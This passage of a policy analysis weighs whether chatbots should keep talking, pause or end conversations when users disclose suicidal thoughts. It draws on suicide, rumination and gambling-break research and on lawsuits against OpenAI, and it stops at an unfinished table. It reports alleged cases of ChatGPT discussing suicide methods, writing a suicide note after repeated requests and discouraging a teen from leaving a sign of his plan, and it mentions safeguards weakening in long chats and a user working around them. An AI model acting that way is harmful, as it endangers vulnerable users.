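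Some data support the objection. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, asked 263 people who had had suicidal thoughts but had never acted on them whether they had ever made a plan to kill themselves. Of the 176 who said no, 65% had thought of a method and 38% of a place. Among those who answered a further question about preparations, 29% had made some. A study that relied only on the first answer would have counted many people as having no plan when they had done a good deal of planning.

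Studies of impulsive suicide attempts are hard to compare because researchers use "impulsive" to describe a personality, an attempt with little prior thought, or an attempt that closely follows a decision. In a study of 212 people who had recently attempted suicide, Bagge, Littlefield and Lee classified 42% of the attempts as impulsive based on time spent contemplating suicide, but 85% based on the time between decision and action. They also noted that no standard assessment exists. *Impulsive suicide attempts among young people* reports that 43.7% of the patients aged 18 to 25 in a Swedish study had made an impulsive attempt, but this figure means little without knowing which definition the researchers used.

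A person can have a long history of suicidality and still move quickly from the final decision to an attempt. The case for a pause depends only on the most dangerous period being short. The Innsbruck data fit this, because two-thirds of the patients had attempted suicide before, yet most acted within minutes of the latest decision. Patients' impulsiveness scores had no clear relationship with how quickly they acted. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* (2026), twelve of the people interviewed, or 80%, described the decision as sudden, but they had been torn between living and dying beforehand and had not resolved that conflict when they acted. Kleiman et al. (2018) cite work by Millner and colleagues showing that thoughts can escalate to an attempt in as little as a day.

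This reply is mostly convincing, and the evidence from barriers supports it, since obstacles can sometimes prevent even planned suicides, but it does not cover everyone. In a study described by ScienceAlert, most people who had attempted suicide had contemplated it for either less than five minutes or more than three hours. In Innsbruck, the patients who took longer also had higher scores for suicidal intent. A 20-minute pause could easily come too late for people who act within minutes and end too soon for those who take hours.

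What happens after the dangerous period also matters. The median volunteer in the Coppersmith study had already had suicidal thoughts on 1,825 days, the equivalent of five years. Helping such a person through one crisis is worthwhile, but they will probably face more.

### How pausing a conversation differs from delaying access to means

The evidence from barriers and waiting periods does not transfer easily to chatbots, because those measures block or delay access to a means of suicide. A crisis interruption pause stops a conversation but leaves the user's access to means unchanged.

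| Measure | What it takes away | How a person could get round it | Evidence on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier at a site | Access to that place | Find another place or method | Large fall at the site, with no clear rise elsewhere |
| Handgun waiting period | A newly bought gun, for several days | Use a gun they already own, or another method | Small fall in gun suicides in one study, uncertain in another |
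| Crisis interruption pause | One chatbot's replies | Act without the chatbot, or open another one | No trial |

Stopping the conversation delays a suicide attempt only if the conversation was contributing to one. It might do so by encouraging the user, as many of the lawsuits allege. A bridge provides no such encouragement, so if the allegations are accurate, stopping the conversation could help more than the comparison with barriers suggests.

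A chatbot might also supply information that makes an attempt easier or more dangerous. Pausing in this case most closely resembles restricting access to means, since the user would have to look elsewhere and might give up. But refusing to provide the information would have the same effect without stopping the rest of the conversation, so this is an argument for refusing more than for pausing.

Alternatively, the user might spend the conversation ruminating. A pause would then help if the user turned to something else, which depends on whether an interruption breaks the train of thought.

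When none of these applies, the pause removes a conversation that was neutral or helpful. For some users, it may even shorten the time before an attempt, because a person typing to a chatbot is usually not attempting suicide. During the four-hour conversation alleged in one lawsuit, the chatbot may have made things worse, but the user was also still alive and could have been persuaded to call someone.

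In the Innsbruck interviews, most patients (83%) were alone when the idea of suicide came to them. All but two said they could have contacted somebody before the attempt, and 63 of the 82 did have some contact, mostly by telephone with a partner, relative or friend. Only 16 of those 63 said that they wanted to die. Deisenhammer and colleagues suggest that talking to a familiar and trusted person may distract someone from suicidal thoughts long enough to get through the crisis. They also note that their sample could not include people for whom such a conversation had worked, because those people never reached the hospital.

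A companion chatbot may play a similar role for some users, who may also tell it things they would not tell a relative. In that case, switching it off without a replacement would be a bad idea. But a relative who hears that someone wants to die can visit or call for help, and a chatbot that keeps talking may only replace a call to that relative. The interviews took place in 2004 and 2005, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

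Among the measures studied at suicide sites, a pause is more like a sign than a barrier. Cox, Owens and colleagues (2013), in *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, distinguish between measures that physically restrict access, signs and telephones that encourage people to seek help, and surveillance and staff training that make someone more likely to step in. A pause screen that displays 988 does roughly what a sign next to a crisis telephone does. Human review might count as surveillance, but only if the moderator does something that reaches the user. Supporters of a pause who cite the success of barriers are relying on evidence about restricting access, the only one of these approaches that a pause does not use.

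Displacement would also be easier with chatbots than with bridges. Someone who finds a barrier on a bridge has to travel or make a new plan, and that effort is probably part of why barriers work. A user whose chatbot pauses can open a competitor's app in a few seconds, so the finding that suicides do not move to nearby bridges gives no reason to expect that users won't switch to another chatbot.

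## Whether interrupting a person calms them

Even if users don't switch to another chatbot when theirs stops replying, they may not calm down. AB 1988's findings are based on the assumption that a pause lowers emotional intensity by interrupting rumination. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea in the laboratory, and gambling researchers have measured what gamblers do after a website locks them out. None of this research was designed to study people in a suicidal crisis, so it is better evidence of how interruptions work than of how much a pause would help.

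### What distraction does to a low mood

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from an eight-minute task that the psychologists Morrow and Nolen-Hoeksema introduced in 1990. As Egan and Smith (2020) describe it in *Rumination Versus Distraction*, each participant gets one of two booklets of 45 items and concentrates on the items one at a time. One booklet directs attention inward, with items such as "Think about whether you feel stressed right now", and the other directs it outward, for example to the shape of the torch on the Statue of Liberty. Participants then rate their mood.

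In the first studies, people with the outward booklet became less sad, while people with the inward booklet stayed about as sad as before. Lyubomirsky, Caldwell and Nolen-Hoeksema (1998) report that some later experiments found that rumination made people sadder. They also cite long-term studies linking a habit of ruminating to longer and more severe low moods.

Wisco and Nolen-Hoeksema (2009) report that rumination worsens mood, compared with distraction, only in people who are already low. They cite a 1993 study by Nolen-Hoeksema and Morrow among others, and suggest that people in a good mood may have nothing painful to dwell on. Egan and Smith counted 16 samples across seven reports. The rumination and distraction booklets affected mood differently in every sample of people with depression or many of its symptoms, and in none of the others. They also mention one study of 60 people that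 narrowly missed statistical significance. This favors a pause, since the people it interrupts would presumably resemble those in whom the effect appears. But the count doesn't show how large the effect was.

Egan and Smith then ran the experiment with 135 pairs of friends. Both friends watched an upsetting video, and one of them did the task while the other waited in a separate room. This time, mood afterwards was much the same whichever booklet the person had used. Even among the 27 participants with possible depression, the difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation and could easily have been due to chance. Knowing that they would soon talk to a friend may have protected people from the effects of ruminating, or it may have stopped the distraction from helping. If it protected them, the prospect of reaching a person could matter more in a crisis than the chatbot's pause.

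The more serious problem for AB 1988 is that these experiments always gave the distracted group something else to think about. A pause stops the conversation and leaves the user with only a message and the offer of a crisis line. Few researchers have compared distraction with doing nothing, which would be the closest match. *Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms*, a systematic review, found that distraction reduced depressed mood more than controls such as sitting quietly. The distracting tasks in the research it covers included describing pictures and playing a board game.

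An empty screen would therefore probably help less than the distraction experiments suggest. It might still help more than continuing to ruminate with a chatbot, but only if the user stops ruminating when the chatbot stops replying. Testing this would require comparing ruminating with sitting quietly. If the chatbot had already changed the subject to films or football, the pause would remove a distraction.

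### Forced breaks in gambling

Forced breaks in gambling are the closest tested parallel to a crisis interruption pause, because they interrupt an absorbing on-screen activity whether or not the person wants to stop. Operators impose them partly because long sessions can put players in a trance-like state, which researchers call dissociation, where they lose track of time and money. A break should give them a chance to notice what they are doing.

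*A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* (Harris and Griffiths, 2017) describes a model that predicts the opposite. In this model, people build up a mental pattern of a habitual behaviour, and interrupting the behaviour before it is complete causes an unpleasant tension that drives them to go back and finish.

In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015) found that breaks from simulated blackjack increased players' craving to continue, and that longer breaks increased it more. The 141 university students played for 15 minutes, then either carried on almost at once or took a break of three or eight minutes, during which they read about Leonardo da Vinci. On a 100-point scale, craving averaged 30 after the short break and 39 after the long one. The article gives 2.41 for students without a break, but this is probably a misprint,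 because the regression results imply a figure of about 20. Both figures are lower than the averages for students who had a break.

Irritation and frustration with the break accounted for about three-fifths of the increase. The breaks did not reduce dissociation either. After another 15 minutes of play, the students who had taken breaks were no more eager to continue than the others, so any direct effect was short-lived.

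Real gamblers behaved differently. Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling operator, already locked players out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous online play. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in spring 2020 that randomly assigned some players to breaks of 5 or 15 minutes. The trial covered 21,129 players and almost 157,000 breaks. The table shows how long players who received no feedback on their spending stayed away after the forced break ended.

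| Length of forced break | Half of the time, players resumed within | A quarter of the time, they stayed away for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 40 minutes |

The 15-minute break had a disproportionately large effect, which may be partly because players who leave the room during a long break are not at the screen when it ends. Players who resumed typically bet about 20% less, whatever the length of the break. This is probably because the breaks interrupted unusually heavy sessions, and lighter sessions tend to follow heavy ones anyway.

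*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) later compared the same players' behaviour before, during and after the trial. Most of the effect faded once everyone returned to 90-second breaks. Only players who had at least ten of the 15-minute breaks kept a clear improvement, waiting 60–66% longer than before the trial. Longer breaks did not drive players away, since about 97% of each group gambled with Norsk Tipping again afterwards.

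An hour-long break had a much larger immediate effect. *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) studied British customers of an online casino operator that began to lock players out for 60 minutes after their tenth deposit in a day. The share who bet again that day after a tenth deposit fell from 99.9% to 55%. The share who bet the next day rose from 66% to 71%, so some people may only have postponed their gambling.

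This before-and-after comparison had no random assignment, and it probably overstates how many people lost the urge to play. A player locked out at 23:30 could not have bet again that day even if they still wanted to. Auer, who contributed to both the Norwegian and British research, also works for neccton, which supplies software to gambling operators.

### Why the gambling studies disagree

The laboratory and field studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Blaszczynski and colleagues asked students how much they wanted to play, while the Norwegian researchers recorded when players came back and how much they bet. A break can annoy people and still lead some of them to stop. Hopfgartner and colleagues infer from the unchanged bets and longer absences that craving did not rise, but they did not ask players about it.

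The situations differed too. The students played for only 15 minutes, had staked none of their own money, and had to remain in the laboratory. Some who craved another round had not enjoyed the game, so they may simply have been bored. The Norwegian players had been gambling for an hour, most already knew the 90-second break, and they could leave whenever they liked.

Whether people leave calm or irritated matters a great deal for a crisis interruption pause. A gambler who leaves annoyed has at least stopped losing money, but a chatbot user who leaves annoyed benefits only if what they do next is safer than the conversation was. The gambling trials measure how long people stay away, which is not in itself a benefit in a crisis. They also provide little evidence that a short stop reduces the urge to continue, since half of the 15-minute breaks ended with the player back within seven minutes.

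### Delays in apps and on social media

Milder interruptions have become common on phones. The app one sec adds a short wait before a chosen app opens, asks the user to reflect, and offers a button to cancel. The dissertation *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app* tested one sec, which a commercial partner helped to develop, in a six-week field study of 280 people and an online experiment with 500. Use of the chosen apps fell, and people reported being more satisfied with their phone use and more aware of it. In the field study, users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open an app.

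The effect changes with time. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) found that long-term users tried to open their chosen apps less often, but continued past the delay in a larger share of those attempts. This could mean that people keep the visits they really want and drop the rest, which is the purpose of the delay app, or that they get used to the delay. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, an experiment with iPhones' built-in features, old habits began to return after a few days.

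Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes*, randomly assigned 70 people to receive full-screen prompts to leave social media or to a control group. The prompts reduced time spent on people's most problematic apps, but over two weeks the two groups did not differ significantly in how their wellbeing, mood or stress changed. The people with the most problematic phone use did report a greater reduction in stress. Only 52 people completed the final survey, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to assume that using an app less makes people calmer.

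Social media companies can also interrupt people just before they share something. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) reviews studies suggesting that asking people to think about accuracy can improve the quality of the news they then share. This change in judgement does not show that anyone became less upset.

All of these interventions interrupt routine actions that people may not care much about. Most users of one sec also installed it because they wanted to use their phones less. Someone describing suicidal thoughts to a chatbot is not acting out of habit and may badly want the conversation to continue.

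### Stops and reminders in chatbots

Chen and Gero tested six ways of making a chatbot harder to use, with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One version showed its answer for only 15 seconds at a time, and another answered only with questions. All six made people work harder and feel more ownership of their writing. The restrictions helped when the extra effort went into the task, but hindered people when it went into managing the interface.

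The researchers had also considered making users wait much longer for each answer, but dropped the idea because a long lockout seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling punitive. They did not test this judgement, and they noted that such delays might suit a tool meant to discourage use. Their concern is relevant to AB 1988 because users may experience a pause as a punishment even though the bill prohibits operators from describing it as one.

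*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), a study of 15 interviews by an AI system, found that long gaps left people unsure whether the bot was still active. A person who has just disclosed a wish to die should not have to wonder about that. AB 1988 addresses this problem by requiring a message as soon as the pause begins.

Even reminders, which are gentler than pauses, may do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a 2026 commentary that repeatedly telling users a chatbot is not human could fail to protect them or even hurt them. They were criticizing rules like the one now in force in New York, which requires such a reminder every three hours. Laestadius told The Independent that the evidence does not support the intuition that reminders reduce attachment. Some people confide in chatbots because they expect a machine not to judge or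 tease them, so being reminded that a chatbot isn't human may only confirm what they already value about it.

According to the commentary, a lonely user could also find it painful to hear that their companion is not human and cannot be reached in this world. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo warns that this might encourage thoughts of dying in order to join the chatbot, and notes that one young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. The two researchers expect the risk to depend on what the user is talking about, with loneliness making a reminder more dangerous.

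A tragic case supports this argument, but the researchers have not tested it in an experiment. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Their warning applies only partly to AB 1988, because neither of the bill's messages has to mention that the chatbot is not human. But when a companion suddenly stops replying until a stranger has read the conversation, the pause is itself a fairly clear reminder that it is not human. For a lonely user, that reminder could come at the worst possible time.

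### Which features of a break helped

Longer breaks kept gamblers away for longer. Hopfgartner and colleagues found that the players who seemed most eager to return, those who normally resumed within seconds, showed the largest proportional increase in waiting time after a 15-minute break. But longer breaks also made the blackjack students more irritable.

AB 1988's pause has no fixed length, and the Norwegian trial offers a hint of how people respond to that. One group of players had a 90-second break with no countdown. They waited a median of 1.0 minute after it ended, compared with 0.6 minutes for players who could see a countdown. Some probably gave up and did something else. That is a good outcome for a gambler, but a person in crisis might find a wait harder to bear without knowing when it will end.

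A substitute activity has the best support in the mood experiments, though the da Vinci reading shows that not every activity works. The activity may need to demand more of the person. In *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, Parke, Dickinson and colleagues (2019) interrupted 74 experienced machine gamblers with a task that made them practise stopping. The three-minute break slowed their betting while they were on a losing streak, according to the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*.

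Contacting 988 is the only activity that AB 1988 requires a pause screen to offer, so a user who won't do that has nothing to do but wait. The bill stops the chatbot's conversational replies but doesn't require the screen to be otherwise empty, so an operator could add a simple, absorbing task. The operator would have to test whether the task would calm suicidal users or insult them.

Choice seems to help as well. The Norwegian players who used a logout button during the break stayed away longest, but they were probably the ones who already wanted to stop. Hopfgartner and colleagues provide better evidence because they gave the button to randomly chosen players. Offering it lengthened the typical wait by 24%, a matter of seconds after a 90-second break. The phone apps give users more choice, because users decide which apps to restrict and can override the delay. AB 1988 gives the user no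 say in when the pause ends or whether it begins, so results from voluntary tools are a poor guide to how people would react to it.

The evidence is mixed on whether adding a message to a break helps. Blaszczynski and colleagues concluded from their experiment that breaks should come with a message prompting players to think about their behaviour. Yet in the Norwegian trial, showing players how much they had bet, won and lost that day made no clear difference to how soon they resumed playing. Messages without a forced stop have even less effect. Auer and Griffiths cite earlier work in which fewer than 1% of online gamblers quit after a simple pop-up, and fewer than 2% after an improved one.

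A pause may be more useful for getting a message across than for calming someone. Blaszczynski and colleagues cite experiments in which players remembered a warning more accurately when it froze the game for 15 seconds. This may be the best argument these studies offer for pausing a chatbot while it displays 988, because a user who can't keep typing has more reason to read the screen. But in another study they cite, about half of the players whose machines froze said they had not read the message.

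## Choosing whether the chatbot should stay, pause or end the conversation

When a user tells a chatbot that they want to die, the operator has three basic options. The chatbot can keep talking within limits, for instance by refusing to help with a suicide plan and offering a crisis line. It can also pause the conversation and resume it later, or end it for good. Continuing may make the crisis worse, but stopping may cut off a person who has told nobody else.

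Harm from a chatbot staying in a conversation is much easier to document than harm from cutting the user off, because it leaves a transcript that a family can find and a lawyer can quote. If a chatbot stops replying and the user then dies, the log ends without recording what happened after the cutoff. Court cases therefore probably undercount the harm from cutting users off, and the best-known case is entirely about a chatbot that stayed.

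### The guidelines at issue in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In October their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed a *First Amended Complaint* accusing OpenAI of deliberately weakening ChatGPT's rules on self-harm to keep users talking. According to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), the amended complaint alleges intentional misconduct instead of reckless indifference, which could raise the damages.

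OpenAI sets out how ChatGPT should behave in written guidelines, which it has called the Model Spec since 2024. The family's case relies on three versions of these guidelines.

| Version | Main instruction on self-harm | Instruction on leaving the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" | None in the passage the family quotes |
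| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and do not encourage or enable self-harm | Do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Much the same, but self-harm no longer appears on the list of disallowed content and falls under a section on taking extra care | Never "change or quit the conversation" |

The 2022 rule, as quoted by the family's lawyers, told ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That is narrower than the lawyers' description of it as a hard stop that kept ChatGPT out of any dialogue about suicide. A user who got a refusal could send another message straight away, and it is unclear whether the rule covered a plain statement of despair. So OpenAI seems to have moved from refusing content to staying in the conversation, and a legislator who restored the 2022 wording would not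 create a pause.

The claim that OpenAI already had the technology to end dangerous conversations similarly confuses refusing a request with ending a conversation. The lawyers' examples are ChatGPT declining to reproduce a copyrighted book and to draw a public figure. In the second, ChatGPT invited the user to ask for something else. OpenAI could surely have built a way to end conversations, but these examples do not show that it had one.

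Crisis counselors keep people talking without enabling self-harm as part of their job. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, therefore seems to have overstated the problem when he told Ostrovsky that the later guidelines contradicted themselves by requiring ChatGPT to do both. A stronger objection is that in 2025 there was good reason to doubt that a chatbot could do both for hours at a time.

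The family also links the February 2025 revision to a jump in Raine's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing fits, but a worsening crisis would also produce more messages. The instruction not to quit the conversation alone cannot explain the jump, because OpenAI had introduced it four months before Raine began using ChatGPT.

### What the flags and the referrals show

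OpenAI's moderation software scored Raine's messages for self-harm as he used ChatGPT. Edelson PC alleges that the software flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. The family alleges that no conversation was ever stopped.

Those numbers give a rough idea of how often AB 1988 might have applied. If every flag had counted as a credible crisis expression, Raine would have had about one every three days in December, enough for an occasional pause. By April he would have had eight or nine every 72 hours, and the chatbot would have been paused much of the time. If the operator had acted only on flags above 90% confidence, there would have been about one every nine days on average, so pauses would have occurred only when those flags clustered. Both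 estimates could be too high, because the 377 flags may include ChatGPT's own messages and the bill counts only the user's. The last photograph Raine uploaded, hours before his death, allegedly scored 0%.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Raine had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, including from crisis resources and people he trusted, Claims Journal (2025) reported. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product and worked around its safeguards. According to The Decoder, it accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal,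 so outsiders cannot check either side's account.

Both sides' numbers could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still discuss suicide methods and offer to draft a suicide note in between, as the family alleges ChatGPT did. In one exchange, Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it.

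If that account is accurate, repeatedly referring Raine to help was not enough while the conversation continued. This is the strongest argument the case offers for going beyond SB 243's duty to refer, but it is much weaker evidence that ending the conversation would have worked. By March, Raine was allegedly spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT and had called it his "primary lifeline". Nobody knows what he would have done if it had stopped responding. But a person reading the exchange about the sign would have had an obvious reason to contact his parents.

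### The order the family wants and where the case stands

The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* reported in August 2025 that the Raines' first filing asked for conversations to be ended automatically. The amended filing still asks the court to order "automatic conversation-termination when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed". It separately asks for refusals that users cannot get around, age verification, and mandatory reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts.

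The requested order is blunter than AB 1988. A single mention would end the conversation, with no warning first and no human review afterward. Read literally, the order would cut off a survivor describing an old attempt and a father asking what to watch for in his daughter's room. It might not cut off someone who says they want to die but mentions no method, although another passage of Edelson PC's filing asks more broadly for termination over "self-harm content". The order also doesn't specify whether the user could start a new chat immediately. If they could, termination would achieve little more than a firm refusal. Otherwise, they would be locked out for an unknown length of time.

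The court is far from deciding this. On 30 January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), included the Raine case over the family's opposition and put the cases on hold until a trial judge took over. In July, lawyers told the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, that the number of suits could double to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, he approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

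By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would spare it the stricter standards of product liability law. There is no sign yet of a trial or of a ruling on whether a chatbot must ever end a conversation.

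### What companies do now

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its rules. At the time, OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy, the Los Angeles Times reported.

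OpenAI has since added parental controls and, in May 2026, a feature called Trusted Contact. A user names someone who agrees to be contacted in a crisis. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the situation and, if the concern is serious, sends the contact a short message without any chat details. OpenAI described the feature to NPR for MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). It also said that ChatGPT refuses harmful requests, encourages users to contact someone they trust, and offers local crisis lines.

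OpenAI has built something close to AB 1988's human review without pausing the chatbot, which suggests that a legislator could require the review without the pause. But users have to opt in. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, called the feature a small step in the right direction and pointed out that a user can switch to an account with no contact set up. She also worried that a user could become more distressed if a friend declined the invitation.

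In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that he began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March and asked whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that the chatbot had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If the allegations are true, the changes OpenAI made in autumn 2025 were not enough to protect him.

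In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its Claude models end a conversation as a last resort when a user stayed abusive after repeated attempts to redirect them. Anthropic described this mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare worth protecting. It told Claude not to end the conversation when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Even a user whose chat was ended for abuse could start a new one immediately. The instruction reflects one developer's judgment that leaving is the wrong response to a crisis, but Anthropic published no trial comparing the effects of staying, pausing and ending the conversation.

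In late 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18, after first limiting their daily chat time. They kept access to other features, such as making videos and stories. A ban like this needs no crisis detection, and it can interrupt a disclosure only at the moment it takes effect. But it also takes open-ended chat away from the many teenagers who were never in crisis, and it does nothing for adults.

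### Evidence that staying can make things worse

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o, the model Raine used, got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time. Its score fell to 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation, according to figures that Edelson PC takes from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, a later model. The second test may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. Still, a model that mishandles about a quarter of such requests should not be the only safeguard against giving a suicidal teenager self-harm instructions.

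Researchers outside the company have found a related weakness in how chatbots respond to delusions. For *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues ran several models through scripted conversations in which a simulated user became steadily more delusional. The models tended to go along with the delusions and often offered no help when the script called for it. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and colleagues analyzed real conversations from people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. Messages that declared romantic interest, or in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were more common in longer conversations.

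The real logs are more convincing than the scripts, but they come only from people who had been harmed, so they cannot show how often conversations go this way. Romance might also lead to long conversations, rather than result from them. Neither study tested the effect of interrupting a conversation.

Newer models probably do better. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models followed its guidance more than 95% of the time in a set of long, difficult conversations. That is a large improvement if it carries over to ordinary use, though OpenAI wrote both the guidance and the test. The remaining failures would still matter because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which MPR News puts at over 1.35 million people.

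The case for stopping a conversation therefore weakens as models improve, and a law written around the failures of GPT-4o could remain in force after those failures are fixed. Legislators could exempt an operator from the pause if its model passes a demanding test over long conversations, but this would require agreement on the test.

### Evidence that being cut off can hurt

Few researchers have studied what happens when a chatbot withdraws from a person in distress, and none appears to have measured suicidal behavior afterward. The closest evidence comes from *"It happened to be the perfect thing"* (2024), for which Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed a small group of people who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Many described the chatbot as a safe place to talk. Some said its safety scripts took away that feeling, and that they felt rejected when they received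 a canned message at their most vulnerable.

The interviewees had volunteered to discuss chatbots they mostly liked, so they were more likely than most users to resent an interruption. Their complaint was also about scripted replies in a conversation that could continue, so the interviews don't show whether silence would feel worse than a script or less insulting.

In *Chatbots and mental health*, De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots often failed to recognize distress in a crisis or respond to it properly. In an experiment, ordinary consumers reacted badly to both unhelpful and risky replies, so a company would do little for its reputation by replacing risky replies with unhelpful ones. But the participants were judging a product, and a reply they disliked might still lead a suicidal person to phone for help.

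The same research group also studied Replika's removal of erotic role play from its companions in 2023. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else, and they mourned it. The companions' personality had changed, but users could still talk to them, so the conversation was not interrupted. The change was also meant to be permanent, which makes it better evidence about termination than about an hour-long pause. It shows that some users experience a product decision as a bereavement. An operator that closes such a user's account during a crisis is taking a serious risk.

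Clinicians disagree about how quickly a chatbot should withdraw from a conversation about suicide. In a September 2025 open letter to OpenAI, which Edelson PC cites, a group of clinicians wanted ChatGPT to respond to any suicidal statement by immediately telling the user that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or 988. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician who has studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide, criticizes replies that do no more than this. He told Fortune (2025) that chatbots mostly put the problem "right back on the person" by telling them to call a hotline and saying goodbye. A doctor can do more than refer a patient to a hotline, and can keep the patient safe until help arrives, even against the patient's wishes.

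### What each choice might have changed for Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she died by suicide in February 2025. That winter she was seeing a therapist and living with her parents, one of whom is a psychologist who studies depression. None of them knew she was suicidal. She had told only ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. Months later, her best friend asked to see her laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents decided not to sue. Her mother shared the log with NPR, and MPR News published NPR's account.

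ChatGPT did much of what SB 243 now requires. When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-part list that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988. Nobody knows whether she called. Her mother, Laura Reiley, thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a dense list of bullet points. ChatGPT also refused twice to write a suicide note, then wrote one the third time she asked.

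Keeping the conversation going under stricter limits would have changed that last step and might have changed the earlier ones. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said she would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and asked what set them off that day. She thought ChatGPT had missed a chance to explore why Rottenberg would not tell her therapist. A better chatbot could have asked. Rottenberg trusted ChatGPT, and nobody else was in a position to ask, which is a real argument for continuing the conversation. But Rottenberg could still have said no, and then nobody else would have known about her suicidal thoughts.

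A 20-minute pause would probably have done little for Rottenberg, because it would have shown her 988, which she had already seen. The April version of AB 1988 might have done more, because a second statement within 72 hours would have sent the conversation to a human moderator. Rottenberg had a therapist and two attentive parents close by, so she was unusually well placed to benefit if the moderator had contacted one of them. But the bill would not have required the moderator to do so, and a warning that a stranger might read her messages could have persuaded her to stop confiding in ChatGPT too.

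Reiley believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's pain would have come out in her relationships with real people, and that her daughter might be alive today. If so, ending the conversations early could have saved her. Reiley knew her daughter and has read the log, so her view deserves weight, but the opposite is also plausible. Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of her distress and had already hidden it from a therapist. If ChatGPT had ended the conversations, she might have told her best friend, opened another chatbot, or told no one.

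If Trusted Contact had existed, it would have depended on her naming someone in advance, and a person determined to keep a secret from her family is among the least likely to do that.

### Comparing the options on both risks

No study has compared the three options directly, so the ratings in this table are judgments from the indirect evidence above.

| Option | Risk that the chatbot feeds the crisis | Risk of shutting the user out |
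|---|---|---|
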